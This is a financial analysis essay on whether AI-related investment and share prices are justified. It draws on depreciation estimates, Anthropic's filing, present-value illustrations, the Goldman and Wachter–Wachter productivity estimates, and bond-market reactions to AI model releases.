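Shorter server lives would also reduce reported profits. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes an estimate that writing off servers over three years would cut the combined market value of five large technology companies by $780 billion, and over two years by $1.6 trillion, assuming investors kept paying the same multiple of profit. Depreciation charges are about to grow quickly even under current accounting. A projection quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026) shows Oracle's yearly depreciation rising from $4 billion in 2025 to as much as $56 billion in 2029, or 28% of its expected revenue.

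The problem may be less severe for two reasons. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, about a third of which pays for real estate and power infrastructure. Both can outlast the first set of chips. Older chips also keep earning revenue while computing power is scarce. Goldman fund managers Dane and Cho concluded after a visit to Silicon Valley that the shortage was limiting the industry's growth (Goldman Sachs).

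The revenue figures are also flawed because some of the biggest buyers of computing power are AI labs that their suppliers partly own. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, but no outside customer has paid for anything. In effect, it has traded computing time for shares. That trade may turn out well if the lab later finds enough customers, but if the lab fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a large customer.

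OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised large sums from hyperscalers and Nvidia, according to Bernstein and Cummings. If the money that returns to these investors as revenue were excluded, other customers would have to provide more to repay the investment.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 gives a clearer view of what customers pay for AI, because the company has no other business. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Fortune*'s article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

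Bernstein and Cummings calculated that Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, more than five times Amazon's ratio in 1999. Anthropic's finances have improved since then, which is the best evidence against their pessimism about the labs. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter, so Covello's statement in August that only chip makers were making money was slightly too strong.

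Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Four more quarters at 47% would bring revenue to about $79 billion a quarter, or more than $300 billion a year. That would be large even compared with the $520 billion to $850 billion that Bernstein and Cummings say the hyperscalers need next year, but the hyperscalers would receive only the part that Anthropic spends on their computers.

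The filing lists about $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company may be able to pay for this from revenue if sales keep multiplying. If sales level off, it will need new money from investors, and the companies building the infrastructure could be left with unrented computers that lose value every year.

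## Whether share prices assume implausible growth

AI companies' shares can be too expensive even if the companies earn back what they spend. AI's value to shareholders depends on how much output it adds, how much of that output goes to owners and how long they have to wait for it.

As an illustration, take an economy with an output of $30 trillion. AI permanently raises output by 1%, or $300 billion a year. Owners of capital receive 40% of this, or $120 billion a year, and the amount then grows with the economy. The present value of an income that grows forever is:

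present value = yearly income / (discount rate − growth rate)

With a 6% discount rate and 2% growth, the $120 billion a year is worth $120 billion / 0.04, or $3 trillion. A 7% gain is worth $21 trillion. These values assume that the whole gain arrives at once and costs nothing to produce. The table relaxes those assumptions one after another.

| Assumptions | 1% gain | 7% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain, discount rate of 6% | $3.0 trillion | $21.0 trillion |
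| Gain arrives in ten years | $2.0 trillion | $14.3 trillion |
| Discount rate also rises to 7% | $1.5 trillion | $10.4 trillion |
| Investment also costs $3 trillion | −$1.5 trillion | $7.4 trillion |

### Goldman's estimate and the rise in share prices

In October 2025, Briggs and his colleagues at Goldman estimated that AI's productivity gains in the United States would bring owners of capital income with a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Edwards (2025) reports in *Don't fear the AI bubble* that in their note, "The AI Spending Boom Is Not Too Big", they used the estimate to defend AI investment.

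A month later, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, who analyze markets at the same bank, used the same $8 trillion to question share prices. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* that AI-related companies had gained over $19 trillion in market value since November 2022, an increase at the very top of the plausible range. Chip companies and private AI labs alone had gained more than $8 trillion. Both arguments can be right, because $8 trillion was far more than companies had spent on AI but far less than the total gain in AI-related companies' market value.

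By July 2026 the bank's baseline had risen to $9 trillion and the gain in market value had reached $27 trillion (Goldman Sachs). In the illustration's $30 trillion economy, an immediate 9% rise in output from AI would justify the $27 trillion. If the rise takes ten years to arrive, it has to be 13%, or 18% with a discount rate of 7%. Goldman's forecast for the United States comes to about 15%, and Acemoglu's to between 1% and 1.5%. So the rise in share prices is hard to explain without a gain in output near the top of the mainstream forecasts.

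The comparison is rough, and some of its flaws make shares look more overpriced than they are. Wilson and Chang point out that the hyperscalers have large businesses outside AI, which may account for part of the $27 trillion. But even if a third of the rise had nothing to do with AI, the remaining $18 trillion would be twice the baseline. Another flaw is that Briggs's estimate covers only US productivity gains, whereas the big chip and cloud companies sell worldwide.

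Another flaw works in the opposite direction. The $9 trillion would go to the owners of all kinds of companies, including those that merely use AI. AI companies could collect all of it only if their customers' shareholders got none of it.

Wilson and Chang think the most credible case for large gains in AI shares is that AI companies will earn an unusually large portion of all profits. Profits could also grow at the expense of wages. If 1% of output moves from workers to owners in the $30 trillion economy, owners receive an extra $300 billion a year, which is worth $7.5 trillion at the original discount rate. This can happen without any growth in output, so high share prices do not necessarily imply high growth.

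Competition from cheap open models could instead leave more of the gain with the firms that use AI, and competition between those firms could pass much of it on to their customers. Wilson and Chang also warn against adding up the expectations for individual companies. If investors price three labs as though each will win 60% of the market, they are assuming an impossible combined share of 180%.

### Profits that depend on the boom

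AI shares look less expensive relative to profits. Expected earnings have risen as fast as share prices in 2026. Profit margins have also risen, whereas in the late 1990s they fell. Wilson and Chang therefore see less risk of a "valuation bubble", in which investors pay too much for each dollar of profit. They see a growing risk of an "earnings bubble", in which the profits don't last.

A share price can be too high even at an unremarkable multiple of earnings if some of those earnings are temporary. Suppose a chip maker earns $100 billion a year and trades at 25 times earnings, for a market value of $2.5 trillion, but half of its profit comes from a building boom that will end in three years. The lasting half is worth $1.25 trillion at the same multiple, and three more years of the other half add at most $150 billion. The company is therefore worth at most $1.4 trillion, at least 44% less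 than its market value.

Wilson and Chang think investors may be overestimating profits beyond the next two or three years, especially at companies that supply the AI boom. Analysts' forecasts are little help in judging this, because analysts can predict healthy profits for the next couple of years and still fail to anticipate what happens once AI investment slows.

### Working backward from the spending

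*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how productive AI must be to justify the spending on it. In the paper's model, a company that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much capital. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If that investment only replaced worn-out equipment, and equipment loses 25% of its value each year, the five companies owned $620 billion of capital.

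Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. That is enough to build up and maintain about 2.7 times the old amount of capital:

(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69

The 0.75 is the old capital that remains after a year of wear. The 1.75 covers the new capital and the replacement of a quarter of it each year for three years. If the managers are investing sensibly, productivity must have risen by the same factor of 2.7.

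Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) describes this as productivity having to "nearly triple". The increase, a factor of 2.7, is in the AI sector's level of productivity, not its growth rate. Because that sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom, the whole economy would be just 5.4% larger by 2030.

A 5.4% gain is still about four times Acemoglu's GDP estimate, but it is less than the rise in share prices seems to require. In the $30 trillion economy, such a gain is worth about $16 trillion on the most generous assumptions in the table.

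To get their larger numbers, Wachter and Wachter also assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. One more jump makes GDP 19.7% higher, and two make it 58.2% higher. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the investment data support only the 5.4% figure.

Wachter and Wachter also derive a growth rate from share prices. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies paid yearly dividends of 1.06% of their market value. They assume that investors require a return of about 8% after inflation. To provide that return, dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year over the long run, much faster than the US economy has ever sustained for decades.

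This estimate depends heavily on the required return. Wachter and Wachter get their 8% by adding a 5% premium for the risk of owning shares to a real interest rate of 2.7%. Damodaran (2026), in *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*, estimates the premium at 3.7%, which lowers the required growth to a little over 5%. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares. With that premium, growth of about 4% would be enough if dividends and buybacks together came to 2.5% of market value. That is still optimistic, but within the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

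The method also can't show that the investment is wise, because it assumes that managers are not wasting money. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds as if it will win, so that together they build too much. To allow for such a race, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity then ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

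### What interest rates should show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates are a better guide than share prices to whether investors expect extremely capable AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders then become scarce, and the real interest rate rises. Economists write this as:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, and σ is how strongly they want to keep consumption even over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear that AI will kill everyone would also raise the rate, since saving would be pointless if everyone died.

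The real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his coauthors concluded that either investors did not expect such AI within decades or the market was badly wrong. By May 2026 the rate had risen to 2.7%, the figure Wachter and Wachter use. If σ is 1 and expected growth explains the whole increase, investors have raised their growth forecast by only 1.1 percentage points a year.

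By the same formula, faster growth may do little for share prices. If σ is 1, each extra percentage point of growth also adds a percentage point to the interest rate, so the gap between the discount rate and growth stays the same, and so does the value of a given income.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested how bond investors react to news about AI. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The theory predicts that impressive models will raise long-term yields (the yearly return on bonds bought at today's price). Instead, yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

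Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. They showed no statistically significant change around the other 13.

The evidence is fairly strong for a short period around each release and weaker for a longer one. Andrews and Farboodi compared the 15 trading days on either side of each release with randomly chosen dates. After they adjusted for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 4%. With 30 days on either side, it was 13%. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of these periods overlap. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear reaction.

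Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations:

- **Lower expected growth.** In a simple model, each release would have to reduce expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to roughly 1.5 points, which is hard to believe.
- **A smaller chance of an extreme outcome.** Investors may have come to think that AI is less likely to cause either human extinction or limitless abundance.
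- **Gains that bypass bondholders.** Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets and the buyers of safe bonds expect to become poorer.
- **More saving by the rich.** If AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain, they may buy more bonds.
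- **Safer government debt.** Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), argue that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt.

If US debt had become safer, as the last explanation holds, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. They also cite Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones. This could be because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though his result doesn't prove it. The releases seem to move bond prices, but nobody can yet tell whether investors expect more growth or less.

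### The rise in yields in September 2026

The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.75% to 5.29% in September 2026. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) mentions strong economic data, but also high inflation and heavy borrowing to build data centers. *Investors see surge in US Treasuries emerging as new market risk* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that analysts blamed oil prices, inflation and increased spending. Given these other explanations, the rise does not by itself show that investors had begun to expect explosive growth.

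Central bankers who met in Bangkok in October also named AI investment as a cause of higher borrowing costs, according to *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Reuters report. They said the spending had come well before the productivity it was supposed to bring. AI can therefore raise interest rates because companies need so much money now, even if nobody expects to be rich later.

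In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) blames government deficits for high yields. He argues that if AI borrowing had been keeping yields high, they should have fallen along with AI shares in early November. They barely moved, which is some evidence for his view, but only from a single week that also included the US midterm elections.

When rates rise because people expect faster growth, profits should grow faster too. If the cause is deficits and heavy borrowing, shareholders face a higher discount rate without faster profit growth to compensate. In the $30 trillion economy, raising the discount rate from 6% to 7% cuts the value of an immediate 7% gain from $21 trillion to $16.8 trillion.

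Damodaran calculates that US shares nevertheless gained $2.5 trillion in value in September, almost $1.5 trillion of it in technology. By the end of the month, the extra return investors could expect from owning shares instead of government bonds had fallen below 4% for the first time in 2026.

### Shares as insurance against AI

Some investors may knowingly pay more for AI shares than the expected profits justify. On average, fire insurance pays out less than it costs, but people buy it because the money comes when they need it most. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to people who could lose their income to AI. If AI takes over their work, AI companies will probably do very well, so owning shares in them would replace part of the lost income.

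In Chen's model, a breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so that investor's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the investor as before. A 1% chance of such a breakthrough each year is enough to make AI shares about twice as expensive as other shares per dollar of dividends.

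Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything except the preface. In the preface he notes that one proposition, though not the one about share prices, is wrong as written.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, by contrast, a breakthrough makes everyone richer, so AI shares pay off when people need the money least. Investors therefore demand a return about three percentage points higher for owning shares once AI dominates the economy. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether the people who set share prices would gain or lose from a breakthrough. Wealthy people own most shares and depend less on wages, so demand for AI shares as insurance is probably weaker than Chen assumes.

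### The case that AI shares are too cheap

People who expect far more from AI can see the same prices as a bargain. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in size within five or six years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter estimate would add $52 trillion a year to output. Musk and Amodei both run companies that need investors' money, which is a reason for some caution about their forecasts.

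The argument does not require large gains from AI to be certain. If AI doubles the output of the $30 trillion economy, owners gain $12 trillion a year, worth $300 trillion at the original discount rate. A 10% chance of that is worth $30 trillion, more than the rise in market value that worries Wilson and Chang.

But such rapid growth would probably also raise interest rates. If the discount rate were 20 percentage points above long-run growth, the $12 trillion a year would be worth only $60 trillion, and a 10% chance of it would be worth $6 trillion. Today's listed companies also might not receive the profits. Open models could push prices down, governments could tax the gains, and some of the companies that profit may be private or may not exist yet.

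Chow and his coauthors therefore advised people who expect such AI soon to bet on rising real interest rates instead of buying AI shares. Rates have risen since then, so the bet would have made money, but heavy borrowing explains the rise at least as well as expectations of explosive growth do.
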